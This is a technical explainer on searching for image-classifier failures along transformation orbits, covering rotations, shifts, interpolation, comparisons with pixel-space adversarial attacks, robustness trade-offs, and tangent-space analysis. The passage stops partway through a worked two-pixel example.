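# Searching for classifier failures along symmetry orbits: rotations, translations and warps

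## Images, transformation groups and decision boundaries

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "horse", "truck" or "the digit 4". Many classifiers that do well on ordinary test pictures give a different label when someone tilts a picture by a few degrees, slides it a few pixels sideways or stretches it slightly, although a person would still label it the same way. *Geometric robustness of deep networks* (Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) shows a photograph of a sorrel, a type of horse, that the network AlexNet labels correctly. After a transformation too small for the eye to notice, AlexNet labels it a basset, a type of dog.

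The transformed copies of a picture form its orbit. Searching for classifier failures means looking through this orbit for a place where the classifier's label changes. The work belongs to the study of adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier err. The alterations here are mild, though, and some occur whenever a photographer tilts the camera.

### Scores, margins and boundaries

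A digital picture is a grid of numbers, which can be written out in one long row as a vector. A picture from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 by 28 grey pixels, so its vector has 784 numbers. A picture from CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so its vector has 3,072. Each picture is then a point in a space with one dimension for each number in its vector.

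The classifier computes a score for each label and returns the label with the highest one. If l is the label it gives to the unaltered picture, and f_j(x) is the score of label j on picture x, the margin is

m(x) = f_l(x) − max f_j(x), with the maximum over all labels j other than l.

Suppose a horse photograph scores 7.1 for "horse" and 5.3 for "dog", with everything else lower, so the margin is 1.8. If a rotation lowers "horse" to 6.0 and raises "dog" to 6.2, the margin becomes −0.2 and the label changes. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the margin is zero, and a boundary crossing is a point on a search path where the label changes. Network scores vary continuously with the pixel values, so along a smooth path the margin cannot go from positive to negative without passing through zero. The margin is therefore more useful to a searcher than the label alone, because it can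 show that a crossing is near before the label changes.

Definitions of an error differ. Kanbak and colleagues count any change from the classifier's original label, even if that label was wrong. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, compare the prediction with the correct label instead. The two definitions are equivalent for images that the classifier initially labels correctly.

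### Groups, actions and orbits

Rotating an image about its centre by 20 degrees and then by 15 gives the same result as rotating it once by 35. A rotation by 0 degrees changes nothing, and a rotation by −20 undoes a rotation by 20. A group is any set of operations that behaves this way: combining two members gives another member, the way successive steps are bracketed doesn't affect the result, one member (the identity) does nothing, and every member has an inverse that undoes it.

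The group itself contains only the turns. A group action is the rule that says what each turn does to a picture. Zhao, Matsuzawa and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Machine Learning Models with NERO*, write it as a function φ that takes a group element and a picture and returns a picture, subject to two conditions:

φ(g, φ(h, x)) = φ(g·h, x) and φ(e, x) = x,

where e is the identity. Applying h and then g must give the same picture as applying the combined operation g·h once. For pictures the usual rule, which Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Manitest*, state for an image I and a transformation τ, is I_τ(x, y) = I(τ⁻¹(x, y)). The inverse looks odd at first, but to find the colour at some place in the new picture one has to go back to the place in the old picture that the colour came from.

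The orbit of x is the set of all pictures φ(g, x) as g runs through the group. For a handwritten 4 and the group of rotations, the orbit contains the 4 at every angle and forms a closed one-dimensional curve in a 784-dimensional space. Two orbits either coincide or have no picture in common. If they shared a picture, we could transform any picture in the first orbit into the shared one, because every transformation has an inverse, and then transform that into any picture in the second.

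A rotation has one parameter, its angle. Larger groups have more, and a search has to set a value for each. The table follows Fawzi and Frossard for rotation and a standard textbook hierarchy, reproduced in a University of Washington lecture, for the other groups.

| Transformation | Parameters | What it allows | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation about the centre | 1 | turning | lengths, and the position of the centre |
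| Translation | 2 | shifting across and up or down | orientation |
| Rigid | 3 | rotation and translation | lengths |
| Similarity | 4 | the same, plus uniform scaling | angles |
| Affine | 6 | the same, plus shear and unequal scaling | parallel lines |
| Projective | 8 | the same, plus the distortion of a tilted viewpoint | straight lines |

These sets are nested, and each is a group, as Reza points out in lecture slides on computer vision. Affine and projective maps warp a picture in a mild sense. Freer warps, which bend straight lines, can have far more parameters.

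### From coordinates to pixels

Most of the experiments on rotations and shifts use the rigid case. Engstrom and colleagues rotate the picture by θ about its centre and then translate it by (δu, δv), so that a pixel at (u, v), counted from the centre, moves to

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu

v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv.

The pixel ten places to the right of the centre moves to (11.66, 5) under a rotation of 30 degrees followed by a shift of 3 pixels along the first axis. No pixel has a first coordinate of 11.66, and nearly every point at nearly every angle also lands between pixels.

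Programs deal with the problem from the other end. For each pixel of the new picture they compute where it came from in the old one, which is again usually a place between pixels, and estimate a value there from the surrounding pixels. Bilinear interpolation, the method in most of this literature, takes a weighted average of the four nearest pixels. *TSS* (2020) gives the exact form. If the source position lies a fraction a of the way from one row to the next and a fraction b of the way from one column to the next, the value is

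(1 − a)(1 − b)·p₀₀ + (1 − a)b·p₀₁ + a(1 − b)·p₁₀ + ab·p₁₁,

where the first index of each pixel value p gives the row and the second the column. With a = 0.25 and b = 0.5 the weights are 0.375, 0.375, 0.125 and 0.125. If the two pixels in the first row are white (1) and the two in the second are black (0), the result is 0.75, a light grey. A sharp edge has become a soft one.

Some source positions lie outside the original picture. When a square image is rotated, its corners leave the frame and empty triangles appear at the frame's corners. The common choice is to fill these with zeros, which are black pixels. This adds content that was not in the original, and whatever left the frame is lost. Engstrom and colleagues therefore also tested two variants. The "black canvas" variant surrounds the picture with black before transforming it so that nothing is cut off, and reflection padding fills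 the gaps with a mirror image of nearby content. Pure shifts allow cleaner options. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, either wraps pixels that leave one side around to the other or crops a shifted window from a larger photograph.

### Why the group laws hold only approximately

On a continuous image, a turn by 10 degrees followed by a turn by −10 gives back exactly the original. On a digital image it does not. The first turn replaces each pixel with an average of four neighbours, and the second averages those averages, so fine lines blur. Corners that left the frame in the first turn come back black. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, measure the discrepancy directly. Writing T_β for a rotation by β followed by interpolation, they define the interpolation error as

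ε(β, γ, x) = T_β(T_γ(x)) − T_{β+γ}(x),

the pixel-by-pixel difference between two turns in succession and one turn by the combined angle. If the group action were exact this would be zero for all angles.

Some image transformations are exact. *Generalization Error of Invariant Classifiers* (2016) considers whole-pixel shifts that wrap around the border and rotations by multiples of 90 degrees. These only rearrange the pixels, so they require no averaging and lose no information. A 16 by 16 pixel image has 256 such shifts and 4 such rotations, giving 1,024 combinations. All shifts and rotations in between, including every small rotation, are approximate.

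Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, avoid this in their theory by assuming that each digital picture is the sampled version of exactly one continuous image, on which the laws do hold. They call this a technical assumption that is typically satisfied in practice, although they concede elsewhere that the correspondence is in general not one-to-one. The assumption is reasonable for proving theorems, but the difference matters in a practical search. A program that reaches 20 degrees through twenty turns of one degree, transforming the latest picture each time, ends up with a blurrier picture than a program that turns the original once. If the label changes on the blurrier picture, the blur may be partly responsible. Computing each candidate directly from the original prevents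 blur from accumulating, but still involves one round of interpolation.

### Why a search covers only part of the orbit

A 6 turned by 180 degrees is a 9, so a classifier that reads digits perfectly must change its answer somewhere along that rotation, and crossing a decision boundary there is not a failure. *A Generative Model of Symmetry Transformations* (2024) notes that a model invariant to all rotations might be unable to tell a 6 from a 9. Smaller rotations can also turn one character into another. *Bucketed PCA Neural Networks with Neurons Mirroring Signals* (2021) gives the example of the digit 1, which becomes the Chinese character for "one" after a quarter turn.

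A label change counts as a failure only if the transformation preserves the true label. If y(x) is the label that a competent person would give x, then y(φ(g, x)) = y(x) must hold for every transformation g that the search may use. This seldom holds for a whole group, so searchers restrict themselves to a search range, a bounded part of the orbit around the original picture. Engstrom and colleagues allow rotations up to 30 degrees and shifts of roughly a tenth of the image width, which is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR10 and 24 pixels for the 299-pixel-wide photographs they use from ImageNet. Yang and colleagues use the same limits on small images and also justify them on the grounds that extreme poses, such as an upside-down tower, rarely occur in the world.

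The search range is not a group, because two turns of 20 degrees are each within a 30-degree limit but together make 40. This matters because photographs do not come with their natural pose marked. If the object in a test picture already leans by 20 degrees, a search of up to 30 degrees either way extends to a lean of 50. Yang and colleagues accept this overshoot deliberately, since a single range for all pictures has to be wide enough for the ones at the edge. They suggest that experiments with people could set the width, by finding the range of angles over which the time a person needs to name the object stays roughly constant.

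Using one range of transformations for all images is a compromise. Urbano, Romero and colleagues (2025) observe in *RECON* that the symmetries of real data are often partial and can differ from one instance to the next. For example, an 8 rotated by 180 degrees is still an 8, but a 6 becomes a 9. Fawzi and Frossard, like Kanbak and colleagues, set no fixed limit and look for the smallest transformation that changes the classifier's label. Their results depend on that transformation being small, because a label change at 8 degrees of rotation is plainly an error, while one at 120 degrees may not be.

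### Invariance and equivariance

An invariant classifier satisfies f(φ(g, x)) = f(x) for all g, so it gives the same output for every picture on an orbit. Its margin is constant along the orbit, so the orbit never crosses the decision boundary. Equivariance is the related property for layers inside a network, whose outputs are arrays with a position and an orientation. An equivariant layer h satisfies h(φ(g, x)) = φ̃(g, h(x)), where φ̃ is a fixed, known action on the outputs. In an object detection example from Zhao and colleagues, if the object moves 5 pixels to the right, the predicted box should also move 5 pixels to the right. Invariance is the special case in which φ̃ does nothing.

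Convolutional networks, the standard design for image recognition for many years, can fail to be shift-invariant because of downsampling, the steps that shrink the array by keeping only some of its values. Researchers long took these networks to be shift-invariant, as Chaman and Dokmanić (2020) recall in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, because a convolutional layer slides one small filter across the whole picture. Except at the borders, shifting the picture therefore shifts the layer's output by the same amount.

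Zhang gives a one-dimensional example. Max-pooling splits the signal [0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1] into pairs and keeps the larger value of each, giving [0, 1, 0, 1]. Shifting the signal by one place, with wraparound, produces [0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0], and the same operation then gives [1, 1, 1, 1]. A one-pixel shift therefore removes the pattern from the output. Taking the larger of two neighbours at every position would have been harmless. The damage comes from keeping only every second result, because the coarser grid cannot represent the detail and turns it into a different pattern, an effect called aliasing.

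A shift by two places would have carried through to the output, because the pairs line up again. Each further halving doubles the shift needed. Zhang's test network for CIFAR10 halves its array five times, so its architecture guarantees an unchanged output only for shifts in multiples of 32 pixels. The pictures are 32 pixels wide, so a wrap-around shift of 32 pixels returns the original picture.

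Chaman and Dokmanić repair this for whole-pixel shifts by letting the content of the array determine which values to keep. *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) argues that such schemes leave the aliasing in place and give no invariance to fractional shifts. This matters because a search within 3 pixels can also try a shift of 1.5. An ordinary convolutional layer offers nothing comparable for rotation unless its filters happen to provide it, because a filter that responds to vertical edges does not turn with the picture. Any tolerance to rotation in such a network comes mostly from its training pictures.

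## How searching an orbit differs from attacking pixels

Most research on adversarial examples uses pixel-space attacks, which may change every pixel value independently as long as the overall change stays small. A search along an orbit also looks for classifier failures, but only among rotated, shifted or warped versions of the image.

### Two maximisation problems

Both searches usually work with the classifier's loss L(x, y), the quantity that training reduces. It is high when the correct label y has a low score compared with the other labels. A pixel-space attack looks for the change δ that solves

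maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε.

The ℓp norm ‖δ‖_p measures the size of the change. With p = ∞ it is the largest change to any single pixel value, and with p = 2 it is the Euclidean length. The ℓ0 version counts how many pixels have changed. The permitted pictures form a ball of radius ε around x. For colour photographs, a common choice is the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255. Stored pixel values run from 0 to 255, so each may rise or fall by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range.

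The orbit problem of Engstrom and colleagues has the same form, but the maximisation runs over the transformation:

maximise L(T(x; δu, δv, θ), y) over rotations θ up to 30 degrees and shifts δu, δv up to 3 pixels.

An attacker who changes the pixels of a CIFAR10 photograph has 3,072 free variables, while one who searches over rotations and shifts has three. The first number grows with image size, reaching 268,203 for an ImageNet photograph 299 pixels wide and high, but the second stays at three.

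With so few variables, a program can try a finely spaced sample of all the candidates. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) does this for vision transformers, networks that process a picture as a collection of patches. It tests every whole-pixel shift of up to 6 pixels in either direction along each axis, giving 13 × 13 = 169 pictures, and then another 169 at half-pixel spacing. A test image counts as correct only if the classifier gets every shifted version right, so the test cannot miss a failure among those shifts. The paper's shift-resistant design lost about 2% of its accuracy, in relative terms, in the "nano" size and less than 1% in the "small" size.

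Exhaustive search is infeasible in pixel space. Even if each of the 3,072 pixel values could only go up or down by a fixed amount, the number of candidates would have 925 digits. Pixel-space attacks therefore usually follow the gradient of the loss. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes repeated small steps in the direction that raises the loss and returns to the ball of allowed perturbations whenever a step leaves it. PGD works well in pixel space but much less well over rotations and shifts.

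### What counts as a similar picture

An adversarial example should look like the original, but nobody has a formula for visual similarity. As Engstrom and colleagues point out, the field settled on small ℓp distance as a substitute because two pictures that are close enough in pixel values look alike. But pictures can also look alike when their pixel values are far apart. For example, shifting a pattern of equally wide black and white stripes by the width of one stripe changes every pixel, yet the picture looks almost the same.

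Suppose a 32 by 32 picture shows vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, alternating between black (0) and white (1). Shifting it sideways by one pixel, with wraparound, turns every black column white and every white column black. A person sees the same fine stripes, but every pixel has changed by the full range. The ℓ∞ distance is 1, almost 32 times the usual radius of 8/255. The ℓ2 distance over the three colour channels is √3072, about 55.4. No picture is further from the original by either measure, and a plain mid-grey one is only half as far away.

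Smaller shifts don't help much. With bilinear interpolation, a shift by a fraction s of a pixel changes every value in this picture by exactly s, so the ball of radius 8/255 contains shifts of up to about 0.03 pixels and no more. (At half a pixel the averaging turns the whole picture grey, so here the interpolation really does destroy the content.)

Stripes are an extreme case, but one sharp edge between black and white is enough, because the ℓ∞ norm measures only the largest change to any pixel. Moving that edge by one pixel gives a distance of 1. MNIST digits are nearly white on black, so most one-pixel shifts of a digit should fall outside even the much larger balls, of radius 0.3 or 0.4, that researchers use for that dataset. Even if a classifier were reliable throughout its ball, that result would cover almost none of a search range of 3 pixels and 30 degrees. Conversely, the search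 would cover almost none of the ball, since hardly any of the images in it are rotated or shifted copies of the original.

### Access to the model and everyday failures

An attacker needs the network's internal weights, or a good substitute for them, to follow a gradient, but can try rotations just by submitting pictures and reading the answers. Some pixel-space attacks also rely on answers alone, but their main difficulty is keeping the number of queries low. Engstrom and colleagues found errors on a large fraction of images by trying only ten random transformations of each, chosen without regard to earlier answers.

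Without an attacker, noise in a camera sensor is also very unlikely to produce the coordinated pixel changes that cause such failures. Suppose the margin of the horse photograph is 1.8, as before, and that it changes by 0.02 for each unit of change in any one pixel value, with values scaled from 0 to 1. A coordinated attack shifts all 3,072 pixel values by 8/255, each in its most damaging direction. To a first approximation, this lowers the margin by 3,072 × 0.02 × 8/255 ≈ 1.93, which is enough to change the label. Random noise of the same size shifts some values in the damaging direction and others in the opposite direction, so the effects mostly cancel and the margin typically moves by only 0.02 × 8/255 × √3072 ≈ 0.03.

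A tilt needs no such coordination. Engstrom and colleagues found that random transformations within the search range lower accuracy by up to about 30 percentage points, and they concluded that the models may be unreliable even in benign settings. But a random tilt is a milder test than the worst tilt in a range, and a wide range can take a search far from everyday conditions. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) searches over rotation and contrast together, within explicit ranges. It tests programs that work out an object's position and orientation from a picture, not classifiers. The mildest range, rotations up to 2 degrees and contrast factors from 0.9 to 1.1, represents standard turbulence with minor changes in lighting. The widest range goes to 30 degrees and factors from 0.4 to 2.5. In that range, the search reduced the survival rate, the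 share of cases that withstand it, to nearly 0%. The paper calls those conditions extreme, so the figure is not an estimate of how often the system would fail in use.

### Whether pixel robustness carries over

The usual defence against pixel-space attacks is adversarial training, which trains the network on images that an attack such as PGD has just altered. If this taught the network to recognise objects more robustly in general, it should also help under rotation. Engstrom and colleagues tested both ordinarily trained networks and networks adversarially trained against ℓ∞ attacks. The table gives their accuracy in per cent, where "worst" means the worst transformation on a grid covering the search range.

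| Data and training | Unaltered | Random rotation and shift | Worst shift | Worst rotation | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.31 | 94.23 | 89.80 | 70.98 | 26.02 |
| MNIST, ℓ∞-trained | 98.65 | 88.02 | 34.13 | 72.03 | 1.20 |
| CIFAR10, ordinary | 92.62 | 60.93 | 66.17 | 24.71 | 2.80 |
| CIFAR10, ℓ∞-trained | 80.21 | 58.33 | 59.02 | 20.98 | 6.02 |

On MNIST, ℓ∞ training made the network much less robust, mainly to shifts. Under the worst shift, the ordinary network still classifies nine in ten digits correctly, while the ℓ∞-trained network manages about one in three. Their results for rotation alone are nearly the same. Under the worst combination of shift and rotation, the ℓ∞-trained network's accuracy is 1.20%. On CIFAR10, the ℓ∞-trained network does slightly better than the ordinary one under the worst combination, 6.02% against 2.80%, but neither accuracy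 is high enough to be usable. It does worse against shifts or rotations alone, and it is also less accurate on unaltered pictures.

Engstrom and colleagues describe robustness to rotations and shifts as largely orthogonal to robustness to pixel changes. Their combined attack rotates and shifts the picture and adds an ℓ∞-bounded perturbation found by PGD. The two losses of accuracy roughly add up. If a transformation alone lowered accuracy by 30 points and pixel changes alone lowered it by 20, the combination would lower it by about 50. This suggests that the two attacks succeed on at least partly different images. If they succeeded on the same ones, the combined loss would be close to the larger of the two. Accuracy can't fall below zero, though, and the worst rotation and shift already reduce an ordinary CIFAR10 network to 2.80%, so pixel changes can lower it little further.

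### A trade-off between the two

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020), in *You can't have it all*, make the stronger claim that improving one kind of robustness progressively worsens the other. Their spatial test is easier to pass than a search because they rotate each test image by a random angle between −θ and +θ, for θ up to 180 degrees, and record how often the label stays the same. They measure pixel robustness by how often the label stays the same under a PGD attack of a given radius.

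One set of experiments trained networks on randomly rotated pictures, using wider and wider ranges of angles. It covered ordinary convolutional networks and versions with rotation-equivariant layers, on MNIST, CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. As the range grew, rotating an image changed the predicted label less often, but PGD changed it more easily. For a CIFAR10 network trained on rotations up to 180 degrees, PGD changed the label on more than half of the test images at a radius of only 2/255. On MNIST, even though the test digits were upright, accuracy under PGD at radius 0.3 fell from around 65% without rotated training pictures to 20% with the full range.

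Kamath and colleagues also used DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest ℓ2 change that alters the label, to estimate how far the test images lie from the decision boundary. For an ordinary network on MNIST, the average distance dropped from about 5 to below 4 as the range of training rotations widened, so learning to ignore rotation had brought the boundary closer to the images in pixel space.

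The converse experiments applied adversarial training with increasing radii, up to 0.4 on MNIST and 8/255 on the CIFAR datasets. Networks trained at larger radii resisted PGD better but changed their predictions more often under random rotations and shifts. TRADES, another adversarial training method, gave the same pattern. Another experiment tried to combine both kinds of robustness by training networks first on shifted images and then adversarially at 8/255, but the adversarial stage undid the gain from the shifts.

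The paper also proves that rotation can lower a classifier's accuracy on an artificial task. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and an input consists of d + 1 numbers. The first, X₀, equals the label with probability p, slightly above one half. Each of the other d numbers, X_t, follows a normal distribution with mean 2c_tY/√d and variance 1, where c is a fixed pattern of +1s and −1s. Each of these d numbers alone barely predicts the label, but a classifier that uses the sign of the sum of all c_tX_t is right at least 97% of the time. "Rotating" an input means shifting the d numbers circularly by some multiple of m places, which misaligns them with c. With a suitable pattern, the classifier's accuracy then drops to 85% or lower.

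The main theorem considers a classifier whose accuracy stays at or above 1 − η under every ℓ∞ attack of size up to 4/√d. Its accuracy A on randomly rotated inputs must satisfy

(1 − m/d)(1 − η) ≤ A ≤ 1 − (m/d)(1 − ηp/(1 − p)).

As p approaches 1/2 and η approaches 0, both sides approach 1 − m/d. When m = d/2, which represents half-turns, this limit is 1/2, the same as guessing.

No classifier reaches this limit. An attack of size 4/√d can move every mean from 2c_tY/√d to −2c_tY/√d, which turns a typical member of one class into a typical member of the other. Only X₀ then still indicates the true label, with probability p. From this, the proof shows that accuracy on unaltered inputs is at most ηp/(1 − p). But the theorem's condition covers every attack up to the stated size, including one that changes nothing, so accuracy on unaltered inputs must also be at least 1 − η. Both bounds can hold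 only if η is at least 1 − p, so η cannot approach 0 while p approaches 1/2. There is also no trade-off for a classifier that uses only X₀. Its accuracy is p under both the attack and rotation, because the attack is too weak to flip X₀ when d is large and rotation leaves X₀ in place. The theorem as stated in *You can't have it all* therefore gives the trade-off little support, and the case for it depends on the experiments.

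Those experiments are broad and consistent, but they concern particular ways of training. Exact invariance doesn't by itself make pixel attacks easier. If adding δ to x changes an invariant classifier's label, then adding the rotated δ to the rotated x changes it too, and rotation preserves the size of the largest pixel change. The classifier is therefore equally vulnerable everywhere on the orbit, but that vulnerability could be high or low. On MNIST, part of the loss of pixel robustness may also come from training on a wide range of angles. A network that has to label a 6 and a 9 correctly at every angle must rely on fine differences between them, which small pixel changes can cancel.

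Later work suggests that the trade-off is not inevitable. The published version of the paper, *Can We Have It All?* (2021), adds a training schedule that gradually introduces harder rotations and harder pixel attacks to improve both kinds of robustness together. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (Wang, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the network's design, using layers equivariant to quarter turns, and in some versions to changes of scale, without adversarial training. A ten-layer network made entirely of equivariant layers kept 64.96% accuracy on CIFAR10 under PGD at radius 0.01, a little under a third of 8/255.

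The benefit depended heavily on which equivariant branches the network had, though. On a version of CIFAR10 with blur, fog and other corruptions, at the same attack radius, a network with a rotation-equivariant branch beside an ordinary one averaged 13.59% accuracy, against 7.28% for a standard network. Adding a scale-equivariant branch lowered that to 2.95%. These results do not directly contradict Kamath and colleagues, because Wang and colleagues compared designs under pixel attacks, whereas the earlier trade-off appeared within a given design, including equivariant ones, as the range of its training rotations widened.

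Small shifts can serve as a defence against pixel attacks. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) shifts the input picture by whole pixels, realigns the network's internal features and combines them. In a comparison on ImageNet, rotating images instead of shifting them improved ResNet-50's accuracy at all the PGD strengths tested, and shifts did better still at the stronger settings of the defence. This may be because PGD tunes its noise to one exact placement of the picture on the pixel grid. The defence works after training, so it avoids the competition between training goals that Kamath and colleagues observed.

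### Labels that should change and don't

A classifier that labels every picture "horse" would pass all these tests, because no rotation or pixel change alters its label. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) uses this constant classifier to introduce a failure that neither search can detect, in which the true label changes but the classifier's label does not. The paper's more realistic example is a digit classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white. Rounding removes most small pixel changes, so the classifier is very robust by the usual measure. But rounding can also make a picture that people read as a 1 identical to one they read as a 4, and the classifier then can't tell them apart.

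Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, trace the problem to the distance measure. Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that alters a picture's true label. If the norm doesn't match human judgement, some other picture with the original label lies further away than ε*. Training for robustness up to a radius below ε* leaves that distant picture unprotected. Training beyond ε* teaches the network to keep its label on a picture whose true label is different. The stripes are close to the worst possible case, because an ℓ∞ ball large enough to include the shifted stripes has radius 1 and includes every possible picture.

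To find such failures, Tramèr and colleagues used orbits for the opposite purpose from a search. They slightly rotated and shifted training digits of other classes to find the one closest to a test digit, then altered the test digit towards it within a fixed pixel budget. Forty people labelled the results, mixed with untouched digits, and an attempt succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. The method succeeded on 21 of 100 digits with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, and on 37 with a budget of 0.4. When one of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand with the larger budget, 88% of the edits succeeded.

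One of the tested classifiers came with a mathematical proof that it labels at least 87% of MNIST test digits correctly under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered digits, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human labels only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited digits, it agreed with the human labels 12% of the time. The proof is sound, but correctness in it means matching the original label, and people no longer read many of the altered digits that way. Among pictures whose human label had changed, with changes limited to 0.4, an undefended network agreed with people on 51%, compared with 8% for Binary-ABS, a defended model with a measured robust accuracy of 60% at that limit.

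Ordinary test accuracy does not expose the fault because MNIST digits are centred and straightened, so crude features can predict their labels. The number of bright pixels, for example, is a fairly good clue to an 8 in MNIST and very hard to disturb with small changes, but it is a poor clue to 8s in general. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only dataset on which networks could withstand large pixel changes. They expect the same conflict in photographs once networks become robust enough, and they cite earlier work in which a change of 16/255 made a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, another ImageNet class.

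They then trained MNIST networks against an adversary that rotates and shifts the digit slightly before adding ℓ∞ noise. Learning both invariances became harder as the noise budget grew. The resulting networks agreed with people on the altered digits more often than networks trained on noise alone, presumably because features such as the exact position of a stroke were no longer reliable. At large budgets, these networks still did worse than an undefended network.

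## Tangent and normal directions, and where boundary crossings lie

Slight rotations and shifts can move a CIFAR10 photograph in at most three independent directions of its 3,072-dimensional pixel space. These directions span the tangent space of the orbit, and all directions perpendicular to them make up the normal space. This split explains how a classifier can be perfectly stable under rotation and still fail under small pixel changes. It also gives two different estimates of how far away a failure is.

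### Tangent vectors

Let T(x; α) be the picture x after a transformation with parameters α = (θ, δu, δv), where α = 0 leaves x unchanged. Differentiating with respect to one parameter at a time gives the tangent vectors

t_θ = ∂T/∂θ, t_u = ∂T/∂δu, t_v = ∂T/∂δv, all taken at α = 0.

Each has 3,072 entries, and each entry is the rate at which one pixel value begins to change. For small parameters,

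T(x; α) ≈ x + θ t_θ + δu t_u + δv t_v.

Simard, Le Cun and colleagues (1998), in *Transformation Invariance in Pattern Recognition*, derive these vectors for a continuous image I(u, v) with its centre at the origin:

t_u = −∂I/∂u, t_v = −∂I/∂v, t_θ = v ∂I/∂u − u ∂I/∂v.

When a picture shifts to the right, each pixel takes the value that was to its left. Pixels therefore get darker where the picture brightens towards the right, which explains the minus sign. The factors u and v appear because rotation moves the outer parts of a picture further than the inner parts. Suppose the brightness rises by 0.1 per pixel along the u axis and is constant along the v axis. At a point ten pixels from the centre along the v axis, the rotation entry is 10 × 0.1 = 1 per radian, or about 0.017 per degree.

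The three vectors also cover rotations about any other point, since such a rotation is a rotation about the centre combined with a shift. When small transformations are combined, their tangent vectors add.

A digital picture has no derivative at a sharp edge, so Simard and colleagues first blur the picture slightly. On handwritten digits of 16 by 16 pixels, a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of one pixel worked best. With more blur, the lower loop of a 5 could close up and make it look like a 6. *Tangent Prop*, an earlier paper by Simard, Victorri and colleagues, estimates the derivative without a formula by rotating the picture through a tiny angle, subtracting the original pixel by pixel, and dividing by the angle.

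Bilinear interpolation has a kink wherever a sampling point falls exactly on a pixel, and in the unaltered picture every sampling point does. Simard and colleagues regard this as harmless in practice and choose one of the two slopes, but it can matter on very fine detail. In the earlier picture of one-pixel stripes, a shift of 0.1 pixels in either direction turns white into 0.9 and black into 0.1. The path of shifted pictures therefore reverses direction at the unaltered picture and has no tangent there.

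Even on smooth pictures, the linear approximation soon becomes inaccurate. A pixel at the border of a CIFAR10 photograph, 16 pixels from the centre, moves 0.28 pixels per degree of rotation. Over 30 degrees it moves 8.4 pixels, which can carry it across several edges in the picture. Simard and colleagues give the example of an 8 moving upwards, which makes some pixels switch between white and black several times. The tangent vector describes only the initial change, and the orbit then curves away from it.

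### Two distances to the boundary

The gradient ∇m lists how fast the margin changes with each pixel value. By the chain rule, a rotation changes the margin at the rate ∇m · t_θ per radian, and the same holds for the shifts. To separate the directions, write the gradient as a sum of two perpendicular parts,

∇m = ∇_T m + ∇_N m,

one in the tangent space and one in the normal space. If the matrix A has the tangent vectors as its columns, and none of them is a combination of the others, the tangential part is

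∇_T m = A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ ∇m.

With a single tangent vector t, this reduces to (∇m · t / ‖t‖²) t, the orthogonal projection of the gradient onto the line through t. The inverse in the general formula corrects for tangent vectors that differ in length or are not orthogonal.

A small step δ changes the margin by about ∇m · δ, which for a given step length is most negative when δ points directly against the gradient. This gives a first-order estimate of the ℓ2 distance to the boundary:

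- in any direction, m / ‖∇m‖
- within the tangent space, m / ‖∇_T m‖.

The estimated distance along the tangent is never smaller than the estimate from the full gradient, because the tangential part of the gradient cannot be longer than the whole. In the horse example from the previous section, the margin is 1.8 and changes by 0.02 per unit of each pixel value, so the gradient has length 0.02 × √3072 ≈ 1.11 and the estimated distance is 1.62. If the tangential part were a tenth as long as the full gradient, the estimated distance along the tangent would be 16.2.

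The orbit can still cross the boundary, because rotations and shifts can also move an image far in pixel space. A distance of 16.2 corresponds to a typical change of 0.29 in each pixel value, which is far beyond the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 but possible when a high-contrast picture rotates. The angle to the boundary matters for a search, and to first order it is m / |∇m · t_θ|. If the margin of 1.8 falls at a rate of 3 per radian, the estimate is 0.6 radians, or 34 degrees, just outside a 30-degree search range, though the estimate is rough at such angles. ManiFool, the search of Kanbak and colleagues, chooses a direction by projecting the gradient onto the tangent space, and recomputes that direction as it moves.

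### Why an invariant classifier's gradient is normal

Suppose a classifier's scores are the same for every picture on the orbit of x. Then m(T(x; α)) = m(x) for all α. The right-hand side doesn't depend on α, so its derivatives are zero, and the chain rule gives

∇m(x) · t_θ = 0, ∇m(x) · t_u = 0, ∇m(x) · t_v = 0.

The gradient is perpendicular to each tangent vector and therefore to every combination of them, so it lies entirely in the normal space. Because its tangential part is zero, the first-order distance to the boundary within the tangent space is infinite. The same argument applies to every other picture on the orbit.

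This proof requires the margin to be differentiable at x, but the margin of a real network has kinks, for instance where two labels tie for second place. Even without differentiability, the orbit of x never crosses a boundary, because the margin is constant along it. Any picture with a different label therefore lies on another orbit, and every picture on that orbit has that same label.

The converse holds only if the slope is zero along the whole path. The change in margin between two points on the orbit is the integral of the slope along the path between them, so the margin is constant if the slope is zero everywhere on that path. A zero slope at a single picture does not prevent the margin from changing elsewhere.

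### A worked example in the plane

Suppose a picture has only two pixels, so the input is a point (x₁, x₂), and the group is rotation about the origin. The orbit of the starting point (1, 0) is the circle of radius 1. At that point, the tangent direction is (0, 1) and the normal direction is (1, 0). The two functions below serve as margins.

| | f = x₁² + x₂² − 0.64 | g = x₁ − 0.8 |
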